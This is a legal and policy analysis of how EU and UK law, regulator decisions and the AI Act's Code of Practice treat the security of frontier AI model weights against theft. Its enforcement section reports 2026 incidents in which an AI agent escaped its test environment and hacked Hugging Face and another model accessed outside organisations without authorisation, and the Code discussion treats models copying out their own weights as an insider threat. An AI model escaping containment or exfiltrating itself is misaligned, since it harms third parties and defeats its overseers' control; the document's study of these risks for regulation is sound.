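The worked example assumed that the developer knew how likely a theft was. A car insurer can estimate the chance of an accident from millions of past cases, but frontier developers are few, their security keeps changing, and some thieves would try to avoid detection. Even several years without a known theft would leave the risk uncertain. If ten developers each operated for three years with a 1 percent annual risk of theft, there would be about a 74 percent chance that none suffered one. At 5 percent a year, the chance would still be about 21 percent. Thirty developer-years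 without a theft are therefore some evidence for the lower figure, but they do not rule out the higher one. This calculation also assumes that the developers would have detected every theft.

It often helps to calculate how effective a measure would have to be to justify its cost. With $105 billion at stake, a measure costing $1 billion a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by about one percentage point. Experts who disagree over whether the reduction is two points or six can then agree that the measure is worth buying. They need a better estimate only if some of them think the reduction is below one point.

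This works less well for extreme losses. If a theft might cause $10 trillion of harm, the same measure would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of that harm by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and no available evidence could distinguish that reduction from zero. Assuming a large enough catastrophe could then make almost any measure seem proportionate. The GDPR's recitals partly guard against this by requiring an objective assessment of risk. For model weights, that should mean evidence that some attacker has the ability and motive to steal them, and a plausible account of how the stolen model would cause the harm.

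The calculation uses an average over many years, which suits losses that a company can absorb and repair, but a theft of weights is permanent. Over ten years, a 5 percent yearly chance of theft becomes a 40 percent chance of at least one theft, while a 1 percent yearly chance becomes just under 10 percent. Overspending on security is much easier to correct, because the company can drop a measure that turns out to be unnecessary. When the evidence is evenly balanced, this difference is a good reason to choose more protection.

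The law does not require numbers, and organisations commonly grade likelihood and severity as low, medium or high. Grades avoid false precision, but someone still has to decide whether a "low" likelihood of a "very high" loss justifies a large expense. Grades also make it easier to leave that decision unexplained, so a regulator should ask for the reasoning behind them.

### Precaution and "as low as reasonably practicable"

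Teichmann compares proportionality with two other ways to decide how much safety is enough: precaution and the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

Under one version of the precautionary principle, people should avoid an action if it might cause severe public harm and scientific certainty is lacking. Taken literally, this might stop a developer from keeping dangerous weights at all. The version in EU policy is milder. Under the Commission's 2000 communication on the principle, public authorities may act before the science is certain, but their measures should be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and remain open to revision. Neither Article 32 nor Article 21 mentions precaution. The principle could still influence how a regulator treats uncertainty. If it did, a developer could not defend weak security merely by arguing that nobody had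 proved a theft was likely.

ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") comes from safety engineering and British workplace law. It divides risks into three zones. Risks in the top zone are intolerable, and nobody may run them. Risks in the bottom zone are so small that they need little attention. An operator must keep reducing risks in the middle zone until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The word "grossly" separates ALARP from ordinary proportionality because it favours safety when costs and benefits are close.

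Of the two measures above, the more expensive one adds $525 million of yearly benefit for another $900 million, so its extra cost is about 1.7 times its extra benefit. Ordinary proportionality would allow the developer to decline it, but ALARP would require it if "grossly" disproportionate meant, for example, more than three times the benefit. But ALARP does not specify whose losses count. If only the developer's own losses counted, the extra half point would be worth $25 million a year, and a cost of $900 million would be grossly disproportionate under any reasonable threshold.

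Teichmann interprets the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run power grids or select job applicants, as an ALARP requirement. Article 9 requires providers to reduce the remaining risk until they can judge it acceptable, and he concludes that they should not deploy a system if even state-of-the-art measures cannot make its risk acceptable. The comparison is useful, but the test of gross disproportion is his interpretation and does not appear in Article 9. Article 9 does not apply to general-purpose models as such, which the Act regulates in a separate chapter.

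The GDPR and NIS2 are worded in terms of ordinary proportionality, so a developer could fairly object if a regulator applied ALARP under either law. But severity is a factor under both laws, and for a very severe risk, proportionality and ALARP will often require the same measures.

The standards differ more clearly over what happens when every worthwhile measure is in place and the risk is still high. Under ALARP, an activity that creates an intolerable risk must stop, and Teichmann's reading of Article 9 has the same effect. The GDPR has a partial equivalent. An organisation that cannot bring a high risk to people's rights under control must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing, and the authority can forbid the processing. Article 21 of NIS2 contains no such step. If cost can limit the level of security it requires, an organisation that has taken every proportionate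 measure may continue, even if a determined attacker could still succeed.

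## How regulators and courts have judged breaches by state-backed hackers

The EU's Court of Justice has confirmed that losing data to an attacker does not by itself put an organisation in breach of the GDPR, but the organisation has to prove that its security measures were good enough. In most of the published cases involving state-backed hackers, the hacked organisation had neglected a basic security measure.

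### The Bulgarian tax agency case

In July 2019, Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computers and put personal data online. The breach affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might use her data to blackmail or even kidnap her. The first court dismissed her claim, reasoning that outsiders had carried out the attack and that she had not proved any failure in the agency's security. Her appeal led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2023 judgment in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21).

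The judges first held that a breach is not enough to show that security was inadequate, which makes Article 32 a duty of means. The article requires security appropriate to the risk, and the judges concluded that the GDPR "in no way purports to eliminate the risks of personal data breaches". They added that the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that their measures comply, which would make no sense if every breach conclusively proved that they did not.

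However, the organisation bears the burden of proving that its measures were appropriate. The judges thought the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove the opposite. Someone whose data leaked from a tax agency, for example, has no access to the agency's logs or security plans. An expert's report doesn't automatically meet the organisation's burden.

A national court reviews the choice of measures in two stages. It first identifies the risks, including their likelihood and severity, and then checks whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art, the cost and the other factors in Article 32. The organisation has "some discretion", but the court must examine what the measures were, how the organisation applied them and what effect they had in practice. A well-written policy is therefore no defence if nobody follows it. The judgment leaves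 open how wide the discretion is, though it should matter most where competent specialists would have disagreed about which measures to choose.

The agency also argued that it could not be liable for an attack by outsiders. The judges rejected this as a general exemption. An organisation escapes liability only if it proves that the damage is not attributable to it, for example because its own failings did not cause the damage. The European Law Blog (2024) links this narrow exemption to the GDPR's aim of giving people strong protection.

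The judgment describes the attackers as cybercriminals, but its reasoning covers attacks by any "third party", which the GDPR defines to include a "public authority, agency or body". A foreign intelligence service fits that definition, so a state-backed attack has no special status. The attacker's strength still matters indirectly, because it affects both the risk and which measures could have worked.

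The case was about compensation, but the judges based the burden of proof on what they called a rule of general application, so the same burden probably applies in investigations by regulators. The same court had also held nine days earlier, in a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, that a regulator may fine an organisation only for an intentional or negligent infringement. An organisation that did everything a careful one would do should therefore not be fined, whoever attacked it.

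### The Electoral Commission's mail server

Britain left the EU before that judgment but kept the text of Article 32 in its own law, the UK GDPR. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has applied that text to a breach by hackers whom the British government linked to China.

The ICO's *Reprimand* of July 2024 concerns the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections. In August 2021, hackers entered its mail server through ProxyShell, a chain of three flaws in Microsoft's software. Microsoft had released patches in April and May. The data at risk came mainly from the electoral register and included the names and home addresses of about 40 million people.

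The Commission also missed a chance to limit the damage. In October 2021, an employee reported that the server was sending spam. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's security agency, strongly recommended a wider investigation. But the Commission considered the incident isolated and was about to move to the cloud, so it did little to the old servers. The hackers were still using their access in August 2022. Auditors later cracked the passwords of 178 active accounts quickly, because the passwords were identical or similar to ones the IT service desk had handed out.

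According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Slams Electoral Commission for Basic Security Failings*, the Electoral Commission had called the attack "complex", and in March 2024 the government attributed it to hackers affiliated with the Chinese state. The ICO gave no weight to either point and referred to "unknown" attackers. It wrote that it expects patching and password management from every organisation that handles personal data, "regardless of potential severity of risk or size of organisation".

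Taken literally, this conflicts with Article 32, which makes the necessary measures depend on the risk. It makes more sense as a judgment that some measures are so cheap and effective that almost no organisation could justify going without them. The attacker's skill probably made little difference in this case. A second intruder used the same flaws in October 2021, which suggests that getting in did not require a state's resources.

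The reprimand is a regulator's formal finding of infringement, not a court judgment. The Commission accepted the finding, and the ICO imposed no fine. The ICO took into account that the Commission had since improved its security, including by adding multi-factor authentication for all users. The ICO (2024) publicly warned other organisations that failing to install updates could lead to enforcement action, "including fines".

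### Equifax and the missed patch

The 2017 breach of the credit reference agency Equifax led to much larger penalties in both the United States and Britain. Hackers took data on about 147 million Americans and up to 13.8 million people in Britain. In February 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that a grand jury had charged four members of China's military with the hack (*Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*).

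The *Final Notice* (2023) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes how the hackers got into Equifax's systems. On March 8, 2017, an American government team warned companies about a flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used tool for building web applications. A patch already existed. Two days later, intruders were scanning Equifax's systems for the flaw. Equifax circulated the warning, but its mailing list was out of date, so some of the staff responsible for patching never received it. Its scanning software also skipped the directory that contained the flaw. The main attack began on May 13 and went undetected until July 29.

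The ICO imposed the first penalty in 2018, before the indictment, fining Equifax's British subsidiary £500,000, the maximum under the law that preceded the GDPR. IAPP's *ICO fines Equifax 500K pounds for data breach* quotes the Information Commissioner saying the company had "no excuse" for failing to follow its own policies and the law.

In the American case, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by federal agencies and states (FTC, 2019). The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, alleged that the intruders had found administrators' passwords in an unencrypted file, and that Equifax had not separated its databases, so intruders who got into one could reach others. No court decided after a trial whether Equifax had taken "reasonable steps", the American standard at issue, so these remained allegations.

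The FCA's decision is the best evidence of how regulators treat a state attacker, because it came more than three years after the indictment. The FCA fined the British subsidiary £11.2 million, after a 30 percent discount for settling. The fine was mainly for failing to supervise the American parent that stored its data and for misleading the public about the breach. The FCA still called the attackers "intruders" and the attack "foreseeable and entirely preventable". The subsidiary had known about serious patching problems at its parent and had done nothing about them.

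The FCA used the attackers' skill as an argument for a stricter duty. It wrote that firms need to keep their software patched because of "increasingly sophisticated threat actors". In the FCA's *Financial watchdog fines Equifax Ltd £11 million*, an official likewise argued that firms must maintain the highest standards because criminals are sophisticated. This argument is reasonable when the missing measure would have stopped the attack, but much less persuasive if the attackers could have defeated the measure anyway.

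### Microsoft's stolen signing key

The closest parallel to a theft of model weights is the theft of a Microsoft signing key, which is also a secret file that a thief could copy unnoticed. Microsoft uses such keys to sign tokens, the digital passes that let people into their accounts, so anyone with a key can forge tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examines how a Chinese hacking group, Storm-0558, used a key from 2016 to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

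The Board was a panel of American officials and private experts with no power to impose fines, and its report contains findings and recommendations, not a legal ruling. It concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred". Its main findings were:

- Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. But it stopped replacing such keys that year, after the manual process caused a major outage, and no automatic alert warned staff about old keys.
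- The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but an error in Microsoft's software let it open business and government accounts too.
- Microsoft did not detect the forged passes. The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert that its own staff had written.
- Other cloud companies had controls that could have blocked or detected this kind of attack.

The Board acknowledged that American agencies considered the hackers highly sophisticated, but did not accept this as an excuse. Investigators had linked the group to thefts from Google in 2009 and the security company RSA in 2011. The Board noted that all the other major cloud companies had worked to redesign their systems against such attacks, while Microsoft had not done enough. It also found that Microsoft's management of risk was not "commensurate with the threat" or with the company's importance to more than a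 billion customers. It recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan for security reforms with specific deadlines.

The Board's reasoning comes close to the European standard, even though the Board was not applying it. Measures that competitors already use are clearly available, and exposure to attack is one of the factors in NIS2.

However, "preventable" is too strong for the theft of the key itself. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, and nine months after discovering the intrusion it still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. The Board could show that the key should have been useless by 2023, but not that ordinary care would have stopped anyone from copying it. The difference matters for model weights because Microsoft could invalidate the key once it knew of the problem, while a developer cannot invalidate stolen weights.

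Microsoft also lacked the logs it needed to reconstruct the theft. Under the burden of proof in C-340/21, a gap like that could lose an organisation its case, because it will struggle to prove that its failings had nothing to do with the loss if it doesn't know how its data was stolen. Since intruders can stay hidden for years, a developer would need to keep detailed records of access to its weights for at least that long.

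### What regulators now treat as the minimum

More recent decisions give a clearer list of the measures regulators expect. The most detailed is the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) for Capita, a British outsourcing company that runs pension schemes and other services. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the attacker was the ransomware group Black Basta, so the case is not direct evidence of how regulators judge breaches by state-backed hackers.

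On March 22, 2023, a Capita employee's computer downloaded a malicious file. Capita took 58 hours to act on the resulting security alert, although its target was one hour, according to ITPro's *Capita fined £14 million after it 'failed to ensure the security'*. By then the intruder had taken over an administrator account with wide powers over the network. The intruder copied nearly a terabyte of data, including personal data on more than 6 million people, and locked the company's systems with ransomware on March 31.

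The ICO objected to the slow response and to the lack of "tiering" for administrator accounts. When an administrator logs in to a Windows computer, a scrambled version of the password remains in the computer's memory, and an intruder there can sometimes use it to log in elsewhere. Tiering limits the damage by dividing accounts and machines into levels, so that an intruder who captures an account for managing ordinary office computers cannot use it to log in to the most important servers. The NCSC had recommended tiering since 2018, and Capita had received at least three warnings about the weakness.

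The ICO first proposed fining Capita £45 million, but reduced this to £14 million after considering Capita's later improvements and other arguments, and after reaching a settlement (ICO, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people*, 2025). Capita admitted liability and agreed not to appeal, so the decision is binding but no court will test its reasoning. Part of the fine fell on a Capita subsidiary that handled pension data for other organisations, which confirms that a company must also secure data it holds for others.

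To decide what was appropriate, the ICO compared Capita's practice with published guidance from the NCSC, Microsoft and standards bodies. Capita was accredited under one of those standards, ISO 27001, but this did not protect it. The ICO also placed Capita in the most demanding of the three groups defined by a widely used set of security controls, because it employed security specialists and held large amounts of sensitive data. A frontier developer would probably belong in the same group.

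Most of this guidance describes the generally accepted rules of technology, the lowest of the three steps on the Kalkar scale. The ICO did not have to decide what the state of the art was, because Capita had fallen short of measures that most specialists already recommended. The same is true of the Electoral Commission's missing patches and the passwords Equifax stored unencrypted. Among these cases, only the Microsoft review tested a company against the practice of a few leading competitors, and it was not a legal decision.

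### Whether good security has worked as a defence

In all these cases, the authorities criticised failings that the organisation could have corrected with familiar measures. The cases therefore establish that an attack by a state does not excuse poor security, but they provide little evidence of how authorities would judge a well-defended organisation breached by an exceptional attack.

The lack of published cases in which the defence succeeded is only weak evidence that regulators would reject it. A regulator that investigates a breach and finds good security will often close the file without publishing a detailed decision, so successful defences may go unreported. Hackers also have little reason to use their best methods on a target with an unpatched server.

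Good practice has at least helped reduce a penalty. The ICO's *London Borough of Hackney reprimanded following cyber attack* (2024) explains why the regulator did not fine a local council over a ransomware attack. The ICO praised the council's governance and training, and acknowledged that the council had tried to replace its patch management system with a "state-of-the-art" one before the attack. But it still found infringements, and its lenient policy towards public bodies also influenced the outcome.

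The closest counterexample is the American health insurer Anthem. It discovered in January 2015 that hackers had broken into records on 78.8 million people, according to a settlement document published by the Alaska Department of Commerce. State insurance regulators jointly examined the company with help from the security firm CrowdStrike. Healthcare Innovation's *California Dept. of Insurance* reports that the team found Anthem "had taken reasonable measures" before the breach and had responded quickly afterwards. In a statement carried by YubaNet, California's insurance commissioner concluded that insurers and regulators "alone cannot stop foreign government assisted cyber attacks".

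That is close to accepting the defence, but it is a weak precedent. The regulators still required Anthem to improve its security, and no court ruled on their finding. The HIPAA Journal reports that the investigators had only medium confidence that a foreign government was behind the attack. State attorneys general later pursued Anthem over the same breach, and the New Jersey Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* records a settlement of claims under state law and the federal health privacy statute. The settlement shows that one authority's approval did not protect Anthem from claims by others, though it does not prove that Anthem's security was poor.

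The defence has a firmer basis in C-340/21. Suppose the GDPR or a similar duty covered a developer's weights, and a state stole them through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to anyone who could fix it. The developer would still have met its duty if it could document that its measures were appropriate to the risk, including the risk of such attacks.

Suppose the developer had also neglected its passwords, but better passwords would have made no difference to the theft. It could avoid paying compensation by proving this. A regulator could still act against it, because the duty to have appropriate security applies whether or not a thief exploits the weakness. In its findings against the Electoral Commission, the ICO mentioned eight further flaws that the hackers had not used.

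None of these decisions resolves the harder case of a developer that had all the familiar measures but had rejected an expensive one that was available and would have stopped the theft. A court would have to decide whether the rejected measure was state of the art and whether its cost was proportionate to the risk. The developer would have to prove that it was entitled to do without the measure.

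## Which laws already require developers to secure model weights

The GDPR and NIS2 both include a security duty tied to the state of the art, but it is uncertain whether either covers model weights. The EU's AI Act clearly covers the weights of the most capable models on the market, but it requires "adequate" protection without defining the word. California, New York and Illinois have also passed frontier model laws that mainly require developers to publish and follow their own safety plans.

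### Personal data inside the weights

The GDPR's security duty applies only to personal data, which means information about an identified or identifiable person. No single number in a weights file refers to anyone, but a model can memorise some of the names, addresses and biographies in its training text. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised and confirmed that about 600 matched the training data word for word. Some of these contained real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

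Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models contain no personal data. It reasoned that training cuts text into fragments and keeps only the statistical relations between them, so the model no longer contains a statement about a particular person. It added that a correct name may appear in an answer by chance, and that attacks that recover training data often take disproportionate effort. On this view, storing a model is not "processing" under the GDPR, but training it on personal data is, as is handling personal data in users' questions and the model's answers.

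The EDPB declined to go that far in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so authorities must assess each model individually. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract the training subjects' data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The authority must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. If the developer's documentation does not support its claim of anonymity, the authority may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

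The EDPB's view is more convincing. If a short prompt reliably retrieves a person's phone number, it hardly matters that the number is spread over millions of weights, just as a compressed file still contains the original document. Hamburg is right that nothing about most people in the training data can be recovered, but the EDPB's test already allows for that. Courts have split over a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image generator's weights were not a copy of its training images, and a week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that they could reproduce.

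An EDPB opinion does not bind a national authority as a judgment would. But if Hamburg refused to follow it in a real case, another authority could take the dispute back to the Board, whose decision would be binding.

If the weights contain personal data, Article 32 of the GDPR would require the developer to give them security appropriate to the risk. A developer that failed to do so could be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Theft of the weights would be a personal data breach, which the developer would have to report within 72 hours unless it was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. But the required level of security would depend only on the risk of harm to the people in the training data.

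If Hamburg is right, stealing only the weights would not be a personal data breach. The developer would still need to secure its training data and its users' conversations, and some of those defences would also protect weights kept on the same network.

The EDPB's test also makes a claim of anonymity depend partly on security, because authorities should consider outsiders who might gain access to the model without the developer's consent. Many developers rely on filters to stop their services from repeating personal data, but a thief who has the weights can run them without the filters. A developer that claims its model is anonymous, and therefore outside Article 32, may have to show either that attempts to extract personal data fail even with the full weights or that nobody is likely to steal them.

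### Frontier developers under NIS2

NIS2 applies to organisations in listed sectors, mostly those with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover and assets. The sectors include energy, hospitals, banking and digital infrastructure, but not AI model development, so NIS2 covers a developer only if it also operates in a listed sector.

The most likely category is "cloud computing service", which the directive defines as a digital service that gives on-demand administration of, and broad remote access to, a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources. The recitals include software as a service, meaning software that customers use over the internet. A developer that sells access to its model through a programming interface seems to fit, because its customers share a pool of chips and each can send far more requests without arranging for more machines. The developer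 could argue that its customers buy text and never administer any computing resources. That argument is stronger for a simple chatbot than for a service on which businesses store data, retrain models and run their own agents.

The category of "data centre service" covers companies that house and operate computing equipment as a service. The recitals exclude data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes, so a developer that trains models in its own building is not a data centre provider. The French developer Mistral, which also rents out computing power, is more clearly covered, as are the cloud businesses of Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

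NIS2 also lists research organisations, whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use. This might describe a young laboratory that is training a model and has no product, but it does not fit a company that earns billions from subscriptions well.

Article 21 covers the systems that organisations use "for their operations or for the provision of their services". A developer classified as a cloud provider must therefore secure the machines that serve customers, and its duty should also cover the training clusters and research networks that hold the newest weights. Network security includes the confidentiality of the data stored on the network. The Commission's implementing regulation of October 2024 adds detailed requirements for cloud providers, including a duty to classify information by the protection it needs. Model weights would presumably need the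 highest level of protection, or close to it.

The directive applies even to a developer without an EU office if it offers a cloud service in the EU. The developer must appoint a representative in a member state, whose authorities then supervise it. For the largest cloud providers, member states must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

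If a developer only trains models and licenses them to a cloud company that sells access, the cloud company would have to secure the weights on its own servers. Because NIS2 requires attention to suppliers, the cloud company might also demand some security from the developer by contract. But the directive would not cover the developer's own training cluster. It is odd for the protection of the same file to depend on how the developer sells it, and this is a good reason not to treat NIS2 as the main law on weight security. Most leading developers do sell access directly, though, and the better reading is that NIS2 covers them.

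### "Adequate" protection under the AI Act

The AI Act avoids both problems because it regulates developers as developers and protects models whether or not they contain personal data. Paragraph 1(d) of *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

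Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not mention model weights, but Recital 115 does. It lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and "model theft" as dangers, and suggests "securing model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" in a way "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". A recital cannot create a duty by itself, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles, and this one would make it hard to argue that the weights are not part of the model.

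The word "adequate" is harder to interpret. Article 55 requires model evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", but omits that phrase from the cybersecurity duty. Neither standard is always stricter, although a developer could argue that legislators deliberately chose a lower one for cybersecurity. Whether protection is adequate depends on the danger, whereas whether it is state of the art depends on the available technology. Protection that is years out of date might be adequate for a model with little capacity for harm, while even the best products on the market might be inadequate for a very dangerous one.

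Article 55 also leaves out the cost of implementation, which both the GDPR and NIS2 include. Cost may still be relevant, since proportionality is a general principle of EU law and the "relevant circumstances" in the recital could include expense. But a developer that relies on cost has less explicit support in the text than it would under the other two laws. The Act defines systemic risk by its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, which gives more explicit support than those laws do for considering harm to third parties. The losses a thief could cause other people therefore clearly count in deciding what security is adequate.

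### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce it. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order providers to reduce risks and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would exceed €9 billion by the estimate of Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

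The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, put the number of recipients at more than thirty. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the AI Office asked, among other things, how providers protect their models from security threats.

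In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. They had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's (2026) summary of the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The security questions include whether the companies' models run in environments they cannot escape.

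These incidents involved models attacking other organisations, so they are not precedents on weight theft. They are still related, because a model that can leave its test environment might also be able to copy out its own weights, and poor isolation makes both easier.

The AI Office probably won't fine developers soon. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's first tool of choice, and says it may use its formal powers if these fail. The office is also short of staff. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Checking whether a developer could keep an intruder away from its weights takes specialists who are scarce even in industry.

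### Models that are still in research or internal use

A developer's newest weights are usually the most attractive to thieves, and they may exist for months before the public can use the model. It is disputed whether the AI Act protects them during that time.

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it is placed on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing on the market, and that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

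The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties of providers of advanced models apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. The text supports this reading. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. Providers must notify the Commission once they know a model will meet the systemic-risk criteria, which can happen before training ends. The recital on cybersecurity mentions "the entire model lifecycle", but qualifies this with "if appropriate".

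Suppose a thief copies a nearly finished model in March and the developer launches it in June. The Commission would hold that the developer already had a duty to protect the weights adequately in March. On the narrow reading, the developer had no such duty under the AI Act until June, when the thief would already have had much the same model for three months. That defeats much of the purpose of the duty, so the Commission's view is better for a model that the developer intends to sell. But a court may hesitate to uphold a fine for conduct that the statute appears to exclude.

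The case for applying the Act is weaker when the developer never means to sell the model. The Commission told MLex that internal use "might" amount to placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". Recital 97 offers some guidance by exempting a provider's own model if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and that do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial product, or generates the training data for its successor, could be essential, while an experimental model that three researchers study and then delete would not be.

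The debate in 2026 has focused on escaped agents, and there is a good argument that the Act's research exclusion does not apply to them. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a real company is no longer in a contained test. Weight theft is the harder case because when an intruder copies an unreleased model from a research cluster, the developer has done nothing outside its own laboratory. An amendment to clarify the Act should therefore address theft separately.

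The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so one lawyer whom MLex quoted was mistaken in thinking that the AI Office could not restrict models at all. Withdrawing a model does little after a theft, so the AI Office's power to require better security in advance is more useful.

### The Security Goal in the Code of Practice

Commitment 6 of the voluntary Code of Practice, published by the European Commission, repeats Article 55's phrase "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". That protection must ensure that the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft are "acceptable". Each provider must define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk in advance.

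The central step is the Security Goal, a statement of the attackers that the provider's measures are meant to stop. The provider writes it, taking into account at least the current and expected capabilities of its models, but the goal has to cover three kinds of attacker:

- **Non-state external threats.** The glossary describes these as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target.
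- **Insider threats.** These include disgruntled employees, senior managers, spies who have taken a job at the company, and AI models that try to copy themselves out. Accidental leaks count too.
- **"Other expected threat actors".** The Code does not define these.

This list is mandatory, because the glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum required. A Security Goal that covered only amateur hackers would breach the Code, however carefully the provider explained it.

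The first of these attackers is a serious threat, because ten specialists working for six months could study a company's staff, write convincing messages to dozens of them and look for weaknesses in its software. But its €1 million budget is small compared with the value of the weights. If they would save a rival company several hundred million euros, the rival could rationally pay far more. The budget is therefore a minimum, and a provider that prepares only for an attacker with that much money has to argue that it does not expect a better-funded one.

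That argument depends on the word "expected", which could mean what the provider itself predicts or what a reasonable provider in its position would predict. The second meaning is better because under the first, a company could reduce its duty by not looking into who might attack it. Evidence of what a reasonable provider would predict could include government warnings, attacks on similar companies and the provider's own records of attempted intrusions.

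### The measures in Appendix 4

Providers must adopt security measures sufficient to meet their Security Goal, including those in Appendix 4 or equivalents. The appendix lists at least one measure for each objective.

| Part of Appendix 4 | Main objectives | Examples of listed measures |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Keep intruders out of the network; reduce phishing, malware and exploitable flaws | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, regular software updates |
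| Protection of the weights | Account for every copy; prevent unauthorised copying and access | Register of all devices that store weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, encryption with at least 256-bit security |
| Software that can reach the weights | Remove unnecessary access; prevent leaks | Access permissions checked at least every six months, security review of the software, limits on the rate of output |
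| Insiders | Prevent infiltration, sabotage and self-copying by models | Background checks, staff training, isolated environments for models |
| Assurance | Test the defences; detect intruders and respond | Simulated attacks, outside reviews, monitoring software and a team that responds to its alerts |

A provider may replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change to the AI Office. For example, the Code suggests keeping encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in a computer. A provider could easily justify keeping them in a separate, tamper-resistant machine instead. It could not justify leaving them on an ordinary server, because that would not meet the objective of preventing unauthorised access.

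This design combines a standard with rules. The objectives are fixed, the listed measures are defaults, and the Security Goal determines how strong the overall protection must be. A provider can implement every listed measure and still fall short if its measures would not stop the attackers named in its goal. Some measures are required only "as appropriate", including independent security reviews, simulated attacks, and confidential computing, which keeps data protected inside the hardware while a chip processes it.

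The two parts on protecting weights and the software around them refer to "unreleased" parameters. "Unreleased" most naturally means unpublished, because Commitment 6 applies until the provider publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. The weights behind a commercial chatbot are therefore covered, even though the model is already on sale.

### Staging, exemption and reporting

A provider may introduce the measures in stages as a model's capabilities grow. This is sensible because a version from the first week of training may be of little use to a thief. However, capabilities could improve faster than a company can rebuild its data centres. The Code partly addresses this risk by requiring providers to consider "expected" capabilities when they set the Security Goal, so a provider should have the defences ready before the model reaches those capabilities.

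Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model with publicly downloadable weights. After Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights, for example, providers no longer had to apply the commitment to models less capable than Kimi K3. Each stronger open release exempts more models, including some that were at the frontier a year earlier.

The Code does not specify how to compare two models that are good at different things. A closed model might be worse than an open one at mathematics and translation but better at finding software flaws. Its capabilities would not be inferior as a whole, and a thief would gain the ability that makes theft dangerous. The exemption should therefore apply only if the open model is at least as capable in every respect that matters for systemic risk. A provider that relied on an average score would expose the public to the risk the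 commitment is meant to control.

Before placing a model on the market, the provider must send the AI Office a Model Report that sets out its Security Goal, its security measures and how they meet the goal. The report must cover how far the measures align with international standards or other guidance, and the Code gives RAND's study of weight security as an example. RAND's levels are thus a benchmark for reporting, and a provider that falls below one has not necessarily breached the Code.

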